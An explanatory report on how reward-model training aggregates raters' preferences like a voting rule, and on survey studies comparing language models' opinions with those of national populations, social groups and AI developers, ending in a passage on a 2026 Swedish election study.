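The Borda result assumes that the reward model can assign any score to each answer and that the data preserve the raters' disagreement. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects first take a majority vote on each pair and then train only on the winner. This is equivalent to using Copeland's rule instead, which ranks answers by how many pairwise votes they win. Copeland's rule would choose A in the immigration example. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* also cites a finding that training respects pairwise majorities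 when a single rater judges each comparison. The choice of how to handle labels can therefore determine whether a model favours the median position or the compromise.

Real reward models also have to score answers they have never seen, so they calculate rewards from general features of the text, which can produce stranger errors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2024 theorem by Ge and colleagues about reward models that add up fixed features with adjustable weights. Such a model can score one answer above a second even when every rater prefers the second. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons, so comparisons that affect the weights more can override a unanimous preference that depends on a tiny difference in features. The proof uses two almost identical answers, so it shows only that the error is possible.

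The scores also depend on the language model each reward model starts from, not just on the raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models keep some of that starting model's values.

### How 60% of opinion becomes nearly all of the answers

When the company trains the main model on these rewards, a modest lead can become overwhelming. In theory, the trained model gives answer y with a probability proportional to

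(starting probability of y) × exp(β × r(y))

where β measures how hard the training pushes for reward, compared with how strongly it holds the model to its starting point.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer one answer, 40% prefer another, and the model starts out giving each answer half the time. The Bradley-Terry rewards differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so the odds in favour of the first answer after training are 1.5 to the power of β. If β is 1, the model gives the more popular answer 60% of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer it. If β is 5, it does so 88% of the time, and if β is 10, 98%. Even a model that began by giving the less popular answer 90% of the time would end up giving the more popular one 86% of the time if β is 10.

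In the immigration example, if β is 10 and the starting probabilities are equal, a model that follows the formula would recommend keeping immigration as it is in more than 99% of its replies. It would recommend the position that 55% of raters liked best in about one reply in 200.

Researchers call this preference collapse. It does no harm when the minority is wrong, as with the capital of Australia. On moral questions, a view held by 40% of people can almost vanish from millions of conversations, even though the reward model reflects it. Training on majority votes makes this worse because it removes the minority's view from the data before the reward model is trained.

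The formula describes an ideal end point, and actual training may stop well short of it. Still, models seem to vary less than people. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which the preferences of 21 language models varied much less than those of 15,000 people in five countries. Preference collapse would explain this, but so would the models' similar training text.

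### Other voting rules

If preference optimisation is already a kind of election, developers could choose its rules deliberately. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Conitzer and colleagues as one of several urging AI developers to learn from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine their preferences. *Differential Voting* (2026) shows that changing the loss, the quantity that training minimises, changes which voting rule training implements. That makes a new rule fairly easy to adopt, but the company still has to choose one, and every rule involves a trade-off. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Borda count can pass over a Condorcet winner, is sensitive to near-copies of an option, and can favour what most people would accept as second best over what a majority strongly wants.

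Ge and colleagues adapted a rule from voting theory that avoids the failures they had found, including not respecting unanimous preferences. The rule works on whole rankings, whereas ordinary training makes many small adjustments to reduce a loss, so companies would have to rebuild part of the process to use it. Halpern and colleagues describe a simpler remedy for the problem with paraphrases, a version of Bradley-Terry training that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. However, somebody has to define "close", and two answers about abortion that look like paraphrases to an engineer may look quite different to a priest.

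A more radical proposal, Nash learning from human feedback, drops the single score. It trains the model to produce answers that raters would prefer, on average, to those of any rival model. If there is a Condorcet winner, the model would ideally always give it, so it would always choose A in the immigration example. In the drug-dose example, where the majority preferences form a cycle, it would give each of the three responses a third of the time. Halpern and colleagues report that, in the worst case, this method loses about as little average welfare as any method can using only pairwise choices. When raters reliably choose what they prefer, the worst case for standard training is at least about twice as bad.

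Nash learning requires training a model against versions of itself, which is more complicated than maximizing a fixed score. It also does nothing to represent minority opinion. If people split 60 to 40 between two answers, the optimal model under this method always gives the majority's answer, unless training also keeps the model near its starting point.

Asking raters better questions would help capture how strongly they feel. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. The average is the same, but someone who cares about fairness might prefer the first. One comparison from each rater isn't enough to distinguish such cases. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that two comparisons from each rater can be enough, under fairly mild assumptions, to work out which types of rater exist and how common they are. The company would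 need to track which choices came from the same person and pay for more of the raters' time.

### Keeping the disagreement

Developers could also model the range of people's preferences instead of reducing them to one ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues built reward models that estimate a range of scores for each answer, with a wide range indicating disagreement. They tested these models on a public dataset in which raters had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but the models weren't given those labels. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. A version that estimated ranges and marked down contested answers did so 13% of the time, and its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. That small loss of accuracy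 is worth accepting for safety, but the method might work poorly for politics, because almost every clear answer about immigration is contested and would be marked down.

Pluralistic alignment is the broader aim of building models that reflect a range of human values. Ali and colleagues summarise three forms that Sorensen and colleagues set out in 2024. A model can present several reasonable answers together, match the spread of opinion in a chosen population, or adopt a particular perspective on request.

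Presenting several answers is the easiest option to add to an existing chatbot, but it makes replies longer, and somebody has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include. It also doesn't work when the model has to act, since an AI agent that screens job applications can't both reject a candidate and invite them to an interview.

If 60% of people held one view and 40% held another, a model that matched the spread of opinion would give the first view in 60% of conversations and the second in the rest. Halpern and colleagues propose doing this by training a set of reward models whose combined choices match those of the raters. Running several models takes more computing power, and the developer still has to choose the population and decide whether to count by person, country or user. Individual users might not like the result. Someone who asked for advice about a dying parent would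 get an answer chosen partly at random, and if a fifth of the population believed something false, the model would assert it a fifth of the time.

Steerable models avoid the lottery by answering from whatever perspective the user asks for. This resembles the tailoring that Collina and colleagues found useful in their theory of competition between AI providers. Tailoring requires information about the user, and Halpern and colleagues warn that a personalised model could narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. Developers would also need to limit which perspectives a user can choose, since few would want a model that argues for genocide on request. They would still have to choose a default answer for users who state no perspective.

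## Surveys that compare model answers with those of populations

A trained model has default answers to most questions. To find out whose answers they resemble, researchers give the model a questionnaire that thousands of people have already filled in.

A model may answer the same question differently each time. Researchers therefore ask each question many times or, if the company allows it, look up the probability that the model gives to each option. They then compare the spread of answers with the spread in a population. The formula they choose to measure the difference affects which models look representative.

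### From American polls to world surveys

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, did this for the United States. They used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They compared nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs with the American public as a whole and with 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65. Their formula uses the Wasserstein distance, W, which is the least effort needed to turn one spread of answers into another. Effort here means the share of answers that has to move, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. If a question has N options, the score is

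1 − W / (N − 1)

so two identical spreads score 1. The formula takes the order of the options into account. If everyone in a group says that easy access to guns contributes "a great deal" to gun violence, a model that says "a fair amount" scores better than one that says "not at all".

Each of the 60 groups was closer in its opinions to the general public than any model was. Most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. All the models poorly reflected the views of widowed people, Mormons and people over 65.

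The base models from both OpenAI and AI21 were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models trained further on human feedback were closest to liberal, well-off and well-educated people, and the newest of them was less like the public overall than the base models. AI21's feedback-trained model stayed close to the base models. Santurkar and colleagues point out that the groups OpenAI's models had moved towards resembled the company's raters, who were mostly young and college-educated and included almost nobody over 65.

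The newest model, text-davinci-003, usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. Its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden, then president, more than 99% of the time. This looks like preference collapse. The model reproduced the most common liberal answer but not how much liberals disagree with one another. Its answers were liberal on average, but on religion they were closer to those of conservatives.

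*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to other countries. It used 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey, a long-running academic project that asks people in dozens of countries about politics, religion and morality. It tested one Anthropic model, whose answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

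Even the countries whose answers were most similar to the model's could differ widely from it on some questions. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of just over 1%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. Anthropic had trained this model partly on written principles that encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States, but these evidently did not outweigh the influence of pre-training text that was mostly in English and human feedback that came mostly from North Americans.

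*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) found that answers from OpenAI's GPT tended to resemble a nation's less the more that nation differed culturally from the United States. The researchers collected 1,000 answers to each question from GPT and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. They then compared GPT's similarity to each nation's average answers with an existing index of cultural distance from the United States. Across the 49 nations in the index, the correlation was −0.70, where −1 would mean that similarity fell in perfect step with distance. GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay and furthest from countries such as Ethiopia and Pakistan. IT Brief Australia reports that Atari's team later repeated the analysis with newer models and Spanish questions and got much the same results.

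In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) told five OpenAI models to answer as "an average human being" or something similar, such as a world citizen. They placed the answers on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which uses ten survey questions to position countries on two axes. One axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance and environmental protection. The other runs from traditional to secular values.

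Of the 107 countries and territories on the map, GPT-4o's answers as an average human were closest to Finland's, at a distance of 0.20, and furthest from Jordan's, at 4.10. All five models leaned towards self-expression. They varied more on the other axis, where GPT-3 and GPT-4 were close to the world average despite being far from it on self-expression.

Tao and colleagues also told the models to answer as a person from a particular country. This cut GPT-4o's average distance from the real countries from 2.42 to 1.57. Its answers as a Jordanian came within 0.36 of those of actual Jordanians, but its answers as a Finn were 2.43 away from those of actual Finns, much farther than its answers as an average human. The Anthropic model was also inaccurate when Durmus and colleagues asked it how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults. It assigned a probability of about 74% to "morally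 unacceptable", the answer that about 31% of Russians gave.

### Ten models and 50,000 Europeans

National averages hide the differences between rich and poor or religious and secular people in the same country. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) looked at both kinds of difference at once, using the 2023–24 wave of the European Social Survey, which had 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. They chose it over the World Values Survey partly because current models have probably been trained on that survey's questions and published results.

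The researchers tested ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek, counting Mistral Medium 3.5 twice because they ran it at two levels of reasoning effort. The 47 questions covered topics such as trust, climate change, gender equality and gay rights, and personal values such as loyalty and success. The researchers asked each model each question 20 times in English and used its most common answer.

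Their value alignment score compares that answer with one person's answer to the same question:

A = 1 − |a_p − a_m| / R

Here a_p is the person's answer, a_m is the model's and R is the number of options. If a person chooses 2 on a five-point scale and the model chooses 4, the score is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. Averaging over all the questions gives a score for each person, and averaging those scores gives a score for a group or population.

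For the whole population, scores ranged from 0.581 for GPT-5.5 to 0.745 for Claude Opus 4.7 on the questions that every model answered. The differences between social groups were smaller, but their direction was similar for most models. Scores rose with education, and noticeably so from master's degrees to doctorates. They also rose with income, and people who felt best off scored 0.0385 higher on average than people who felt worst off. Less religious people scored higher than more religious people. Muslims had the lowest scores of any social group, 0.051 below Protestants.

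On a five-point scale, 0.0385 is about a fifth of a step per question, too small to notice in a single conversation. Countries differed more. Sweden had the highest average and Bulgaria the lowest, a gap of 0.0896, or nearly half a step. Differences between countries may also explain some of the gap between religions, since many of Europe's Protestants live in the Nordic countries.

Wightman and colleagues tested whether Sweden scores higher only because more of its people are educated and well off. When they reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of social characteristics, the gaps between countries barely narrowed. For Claude Opus 4.6, for example, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294.

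They also tried to predict each person's score from country and 15 social characteristics, including education, income and religion. Country alone explained 7.3% to 27.8% of the variation, depending on the model. The social characteristics together explained about as much or somewhat less, and combining them with country explained 27.8% to 42.8%. More than half of the variation is therefore among people who live in the same country and have similar social positions.

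The choice of questions affects these figures. On the 21 questions about personal values, country explained much less of the variation for most of the models. The wider set includes current political issues, and answers to these may depend on a country's politics and media. Wightman and colleagues also suspect that questions about gay rights and gender equality account for part of the gaps between religious and secular people and between men and women. Most models either support equal rights on these questions or refuse to answer.

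### Why the score peaks at the median answer

If a model moves its answer to a question up one step, it gets one step closer to everyone above its old answer and one step further from everyone else. The move raises its average score only if more than half of the people are above the old answer. The same reasoning applies to moving down, so the best possible answer is the median, which has no majority on either side.

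A model that gave the median answer to every question would get the highest possible score, even if, as in the budget example, nobody held that combination of views. But a model can also score well by avoiding commitment, which makes the score a less reliable test of whether models match the median human.

Suppose that respondents are spread evenly over a five-point scale, with 20% on each option. A model that chooses the midpoint is 1.2 steps away from them on average, so it scores 1 − 1.2/5, or 0.76. A model that chooses either end is two steps away on average and scores 0.60. A respondent picked at random differs from the population by 1.6 steps on average and would score 0.68. A model that always chose the midpoint would therefore seem better aligned with the population than a typical member of it.

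The formula that Santurkar and colleagues used gives a different ranking, because it compares whole spreads of answers.

| Answers | Score against individuals (Wightman and colleagues) | Score against the whole spread (Santurkar and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the midpoint | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Always the same end of the scale | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Spread evenly, as the respondents are | 0.68 | 1.00 |

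The first formula is best for testing whether a model is close to the median, and the second for testing whether it reflects the range of opinion. A model designed to match the spread of opinion, one of the forms of pluralistic alignment described earlier, would do badly on the first test.

The midpoint scores well only where opinion is balanced. If 40% of people strongly agree with a statement, 35% agree, 15% are neutral and 5% choose each of the other two options, the median answer is "agree", which scores 0.84. "Strongly agree" scores 0.80 and the midpoint 0.74. Evasive answers therefore lower a model's score on questions where the public clearly favors one side.

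This makes it risky to rank the ten models by their scores. Wightman and colleagues single out Mistral Large as a model that tends to choose middle answers, and also name Claude Opus 4.7 in their main text and Claude Opus 4.6 in their appendix. These three models have the three highest scores, at 0.708, 0.745 and 0.703. We can't tell from the scores alone whether Claude shares more of Europeans' views than GPT does or is just more noncommittal.

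The gaps between social groups are more reliable than the overall scores. When Wightman and colleagues redrew the models' answers at random from the 20 tries, the overall scores changed noticeably, but the gaps stayed about the same. Some groups choose extreme answers more often than others, which lowers their scores with any model that favours the middle. To see how much this mattered, the researchers calculated the scores of an imaginary model that always chose the midpoint. Its pattern of gaps could not explain the main findings, although it may account for some of the smaller ones.

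Refusals are harder to deal with. Claude Opus 4.7 refused or gave an invalid answer about 21% of the time, compared with less than 1% for Mistral Large, and the score doesn't penalize this. Each question was asked 20 times, so a model that refused 19 times would have its position decided by the one remaining answer. If any model gave no valid answer in 20 tries, the question was dropped for every model. This removed eight questions, including one about where the respondent stands between left and right and one about how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. Refusals can therefore remove the questions on which a model might have differed most from the public. Santurkar and colleagues had less of a problem with this because their models rarely refused multiple-choice questions.

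### The missing world median

Europe has less than a tenth of the world's people, so even a perfect score there would not show that a model matches the median of humanity. Wightman and colleagues also did not weight countries by population, because they didn't want the largest ones to dominate, so one Icelander counts for roughly 75 times as much as one German. That makes sense for comparing countries, but the resulting median is not that of all Europeans counted equally.

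Other recent studies also leave out much of the world. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B (from the Chinese company Alibaba) on 101 questions from the World Values Survey. The 13 countries it covered, including India, China, Kenya and Egypt, contain a large share of humanity, but Kenya was the only one in sub-Saharan Africa.

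Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, came closer to a world benchmark by comparing eight models with people in 66 countries and regions on 144 questions and calculating an average human distribution of answers. A model that reflected humanity in general should match each country's answers about as closely as that average does. DeepSeek-R1 did so for the United States, and it was closer than the average to some other developed countries. It was further than the average from most countries, especially developing ones such as Egypt, Libya and Myanmar. Although DeepSeek-R1 is a Chinese model, its answers were not especially close to Chinese opinion.

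These results count against the idea that models match the middle of world opinion, but the method has a weakness. Liu and colleagues showed each model five examples, then asked it to state percentages for the answer options. A model could answer with its best guess about what people think, so its score may reflect its knowledge of public opinion as well as its own leanings. GPT-5 did best, with an average score of 0.862 across countries. That score can't be compared with GPT-5.5's 0.581 in the European study, because one formula compares spreads of answers and the other compares individuals.

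The difference in method may also explain a disagreement about language. Durmus and colleagues translated questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish and found that the model's answers did not become most similar to those of people who speak those languages. Liu and colleagues used the survey's own translations and found that asking in a country's language brought the models' answers closer to those of its people in more than 82% of cases. Liu and colleagues also tested mostly newer models, and a question in Chinese may prompt a model to estimate what Chinese people think.

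Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, measured how far 106 models were from the average human values profile. They put 150,000 queries to each model and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. They converted all the answers into scores on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security, tradition and self-direction. For comparison, the typical human distance from the average profile was 0.527.

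Most of the listed models were further from the average than a typical person is. Claude Opus 4.6 was at 0.608, GPT-5 at 0.974 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1.505. Doubao 1.5, from the Chinese company ByteDance, was almost exactly as far away as a typical person, at 0.536. The only listed models closer than a typical person were two small ones from Tencent, another Chinese company. Many of the leading models were most like respondents who value excitement, power and independence, a group that makes up only about a tenth of the people surveyed. About half of the models also varied less in their answers than the people of any country did.

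These results give some support to the idea that a model's values might belong to no human group. Atari and colleagues had already found that GPT was closest to people in WEIRD societies but was still an outlier on some dimensions of opinion. But it's hard to say what a taste for excitement would mean in a chatbot, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that training may just amplify whatever sounds most positive. Some of the gap between the models and people may also come from the method, because the models were placed in 625 scenarios with different economic conditions, social norms, risks and hierarchies, while the human respondents had only answered a survey.

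Questionnaires written for people may also miss what is distinctive about models. In *Beyond Human Norms*, Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024) asked more than 30 models to name the values behind their responses, then grouped the resulting words. The largest themes were competence, character and integrity. The words under competence, such as "accuracy" and "helpful", seem to describe doing a job well more than a moral outlook. Any such answers may or may not predict what a model does.

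None of the studies from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare models with a world median that counts each person once. The World Values Survey interviews at least about a thousand people in each country, whatever its size, so a simple average of its respondents comes closer to giving each country equal weight than each person. Weighting the answers by population would be easy, but countries without a recent survey are a bigger problem because weighting can't make up for their missing data.

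### Developers or online text

Models' answers tend to be closest to those of educated, secular, well-off people in rich Western countries. Developers could have produced this pattern by passing on their outlook, but none of these studies surveyed any developers. The pattern could also come from online text used in training, since its writers come largely from the same societies.

*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) explains that people outside WEIRD societies are less likely to be able to read and write, to use the internet, or to have writing that AI companies can easily obtain. *Implicit bias in digital health*, which compared models with surveys of attitudes to health, found that the models represented internet users' attitudes more accurately than other people's, and did better for countries where more people are online. It concludes that access to data is the fundamental source of the bias,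 but a comparison of finished models can't establish that, because internet users are also richer and better educated on average, as AI developers are.

National statistics have the same problem. Atari and colleagues found that GPT's resemblance to a country had a correlation of 0.69 with the share of its people who use the internet and 0.85 with income per person. The higher correlation with income doesn't establish that wealth explains the resemblance better than online text does, because rich countries tend to be well connected and the share of people online is only a rough guide to how much text a country produces.

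In the European data, people who spend the most time online had above-average scores, as the online-text explanation predicts, but so did people who spend the least. Wightman and colleagues have no explanation for the second finding, and neither of the explanations above obviously accounts for it. More than a fifth of respondents have no data on internet time.

Tao and colleagues accept that their results can't separate the possible effects of English prompts, skewed training text and the values of OpenAI's American staff. Results from Atari's Spanish questions and Durmus and colleagues' translations suggest that the language of the prompt isn't the whole explanation, so training text and staff values remain possible causes.

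Comparing models before and after further training gives better evidence of where their opinions come from. The base models that Santurkar and colleagues tested had learned from online text, and their answers were closest to those of lower-income moderates. The answers of OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closest to those of well-off liberals. Online text alone can't easily explain that difference, so OpenAI's later training probably contributed, perhaps through the raters, the example conversations or the staff's instructions. However, Durmus and colleagues found that the amount of training on human feedback had no strong effect on which countries their Anthropic model resembled.

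## What developers believe, and whether their models differ accordingly

Several groups have surveyed people who research or build AI and compared their answers with the public's. Most of the questions were about AI itself, so there is much less evidence about developers' moral and political values.

### What people who work on AI think about it

The largest of these surveys took place in the United States in 2024. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 5,410 adults with those of 1,013 AI experts found through the programmes of 21 AI conferences. The experts were far more optimistic about AI's effect on the country, and 76% of them thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. But majorities of both groups worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI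 than that it would do too much.

Experts also disagreed with one another. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Among male experts, 63% expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36% of female experts. People who speak at AI conferences are therefore an imperfect guide to the staff who build commercial models. McClain and colleagues did not try to estimate the make-up of the AI workforce.

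For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults about AI systems that could have experiences such as pleasure and pain. The two groups made similar forecasts, with the median researcher giving a 70% chance that such systems would exist by 2100 and the median member of the public giving 60%. They differed more on regulation. Two thirds of the public wanted governments to regulate such systems immediately, while researchers were almost evenly split.

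For *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 76 practitioners from universities and industry and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe. They recruited people through university mailing lists, social media and industry contacts, so their percentages may not hold for either group as a whole, but the gaps they found between the two groups are large.

| View | Public | People who work on AI | Survey |
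|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% | McClain and colleagues |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 64% | 39% | McClain and colleagues |
| I want more control over how AI is used in my life | 55% | 57% | McClain and colleagues |
| Developers should never build AI that has subjective experience | 41% | 17% | Dreksler and colleagues |
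| Companies should be free to train on public data without copyright holders' consent | 4% | 31% | Loakman and Lin |
| AI is incapable of creativity (strongly held) | 74% | 32% | Loakman and Lin |

Most of these gaps concern predictions about AI or rules for it, and they imply little about views on other issues. Someone who expects AI to be good for the country could hold any view on abortion. The questions about copyright and building AI that can suffer are moral ones, but practitioners also have a stake in the answers. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may find it burdensome to get permission for training data, and that faster research can help their careers. If developers passed these views on to their models, the effect would probably be clearest in what chatbots say about AI.

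### Developers' moral and political values

Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) came closer to measuring developers' values in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*. They surveyed 175 AI practitioners, a representative sample of 743 Americans, and 755 crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online such as labelling data. Participants picked the five most important of 12 values for AI systems, including fairness, privacy and safety. They then rated some of the values in particular situations, such as a bank using AI to screen loan applications, and said which value a product team should put first when two conflicted.

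On average, practitioners rated the values as less important than the other groups did. They chose fairness more often than the public did, while the public put more emphasis on safety, privacy and performance. The crowdworkers' priorities were similar to the public's, according to the summary in Roberts and Zarrin's *From Values to Frameworks* (2025). Crowdworkers often do the same kind of work as the raters who judge chatbots' answers, so a company's raters and its staff may well have different values.

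Politics may explain part of the gap over fairness. Liberal participants gave fairness a higher priority than conservatives did, so the practitioners may have been more liberal than the public. Even if they were, the liberal lean of most chatbots would be weak evidence of the practitioners' influence, because the people who write English web text may lean the same way. The practitioner sample was also small and included people who worked on many kinds of AI besides chatbots.

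Even developers with distinctive values may not apply them at work. Roberts and Zarrin interviewed 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents and gave them dilemmas, such as whether an agent should use tactics that are aggressive but legal. Most rarely appealed to ethical values. Many reasoned from the law, company policy or business needs, and some thought customers should decide how to use the product. One software engineer asked whether it would be OneNote's fault if he used the note-taking program to plan a robbery. A product manager, by contrast, said that something could be legal and still wrong. Eleven interviews are too few to show how common either attitude is. But if most AI staff think like the engineer, a company's lawyers and customers could influence its models more than its engineers' politics do.

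Much less is known about developers outside the West. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of how people in industry try to develop AI responsibly. About 80% of the studies included participants from the United States, and only nine included anyone from Asia. Most of this research is about how people work, so it would reveal little about their politics even if it covered more countries.

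None of these surveys tested a model, and the studies that compared models with populations didn't survey developers. Researchers could easily start a direct comparison by asking models whether a product team should put fairness ahead of performance, a question Jakesch and colleagues have already asked practitioners, crowdworkers and the public. For immigration or abortion, researchers would have to ask developers new questions and persuade AI company staff to answer them.

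### Models from different countries

Without such data, researchers have to look for a creator effect indirectly, by comparing models from different countries or from owners known for different politics.

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models about 3,991 people with some political relevance, mostly politicians but also activists, economists and comedians. The models came from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. The researchers prompted each model in whichever of the United Nations' six official languages it supported.

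The researchers measured the models' opinions indirectly. They first gave each model a simple request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They also tagged each person with political positions, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, so they could calculate how favourably each model described the people with each of the 61 tags.

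This method is closer to how people use chatbots than a questionnaire is, but the second step makes the results harder to interpret. If a Chinese model rates its own description of a dissident as negative, the description may be hostile, or the model may treat any writing about a dissident as disapproving.

The models' ratings broadly matched their origins. Western models rated people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups more favourably than other models did. The sharpest contrast was between American models prompted in English and Chinese models prompted in Chinese. The American models gave higher ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models favoured Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

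Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable to people with progressive values, and xAI's Grok to people who stood for national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Grok's result fits xAI's reputation, but the owners' politics don't easily explain why Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were similar to Grok and Meta's were similar to Gemini.

The size of the creator effect is less clear. Buyl and colleagues treated each model in each language as a separate respondent and used a statistical method to find the few axes along which the results varied most. One axis, from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7% of the variation. Another, from criticism of China to support for a world with several centres of power and free markets, accounted for 11.3%. The differences had a clear political pattern, but these percentages don't measure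 developers' influence, because the prompt language also affected where a respondent fell on each axis. Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, reported on the study when it appeared in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the effects might be relatively small in isolation but could matter because so many people use the models.

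In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested more directly whether models side with their developers' countries. They wrote short accounts of disputes between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace, and the other country says the pilot made a navigation error. They asked the model which country had acted more justifiably and which had acted less justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles and the order of their names so that a model couldn't seem to favour China just because China came first or was the victim.

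The test covered small models from seven companies, both as base models and after the companies had trained them to be assistants. In six of the seven cases, the later training moved the model towards its developer's side. All three Western models became less favourable to China, and three of the four Chinese models became more favourable to it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed the most. The base model was close to neutral, but the finished one favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1, even though the questions were in English.

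The other six models provide much weaker evidence. If each model had an even chance of moving either way, a split as lopsided as six to one would happen about one time in eight. A test that accounts for the size of the changes gives a stronger result (p = 0.032), but Qwen contributes a lot to it. No other Chinese model ended up clearly favouring China. The model from the French company Mistral favoured France when prompted in French, but not in English.

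### Chinese and American models on everyday ethics

The best evidence against a creator effect comes from *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, which compared ten Chinese and ten American models with people from both countries. The researchers used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 36 statements about matters such as care, loyalty and respect for authority, and 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and casual sex can be justified. They gave each questionnaire to each model 20 times and averaged the answers.

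They then measured how similar each model's answers were to each person's. Some people give high ratings to almost everything, so the researchers first rescaled every set of answers to have an average of zero. The similarity between a person p and a model m is

Σ pᵢmᵢ / (√Σpᵢ² × √Σmᵢ²)

where pᵢ and mᵢ are their rescaled answers to question i. The result is 1 if the model and the person rank the actions in the same way and by the same relative amounts, 0 if their answers are unrelated, and −1 if they are exact opposites.

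Every model's answers were more similar to those of Americans than to those of Chinese people. To see whether this depended on where the model came from, the researchers fitted a regression, which estimates how much each factor contributes to the similarity. On the World Values Survey questions, the difference between Chinese and American participants for a given model comes out as

−0.30 + 0.03 × O

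where O is 0.5 for a Chinese model and −0.5 for an American one. American models were therefore about 0.315 less similar to Chinese participants than to American ones, and Chinese models about 0.285 less similar. Being made in China reduced the American lean by only about a tenth. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the researchers found no significant difference between Chinese and American models.

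A few questions contributed most to the lean. The models and the American participants were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese participants, and less accepting of corporal punishment and of claiming government benefits without being entitled to them. The Chinese models were, if anything, slightly more accepting of homosexuality than the American ones.

Five models refused to answer some of the World Values Survey questions in all 20 attempts, so the regression for that questionnaire leaves them out. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire distinguishes poorly between Chinese and American participants, since the Chinese participants' average answers were slightly more similar to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. The World Values Survey questions separated the two groups, so they provide better evidence.

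An earlier study that the researchers discuss found that two American models expressed individualist values and two Chinese models expressed collectivist ones. But it compared them with only 30 people, all Chinese university students. The later study deserves more weight because it is much larger and used newer models.

### Swedish politics and the exception of Grok

The 2026 Swedish election gave researchers a chance to test models in a country where none of the leading AI companies is based. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) took 97 proposals from popular Swedish voting guides, which help people find the party closest to their views, and added ten of their own. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech, an opinion piece or a social media caption. They wrote each request in three versions, one neutral, one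 asking for a text in favour of the proposal and one asking for a text against it. Six models produced 148,302 responses in all.

Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each text supported the proposal, opposed it or was balanced. The researchers scored texts that argued only for the proposal as 2 and those that argued only against it as −2. To analyse the models' positions, they used the neutral requests. For example, of Grok's responses about introducing a third legal gender, 12 were mainly or wholly in favour, 37 were mainly or wholly against, 25 were balanced and three were refusals. Leaving out the refusals, Grok's average score was −0.46. The other five models averaged 0.83.

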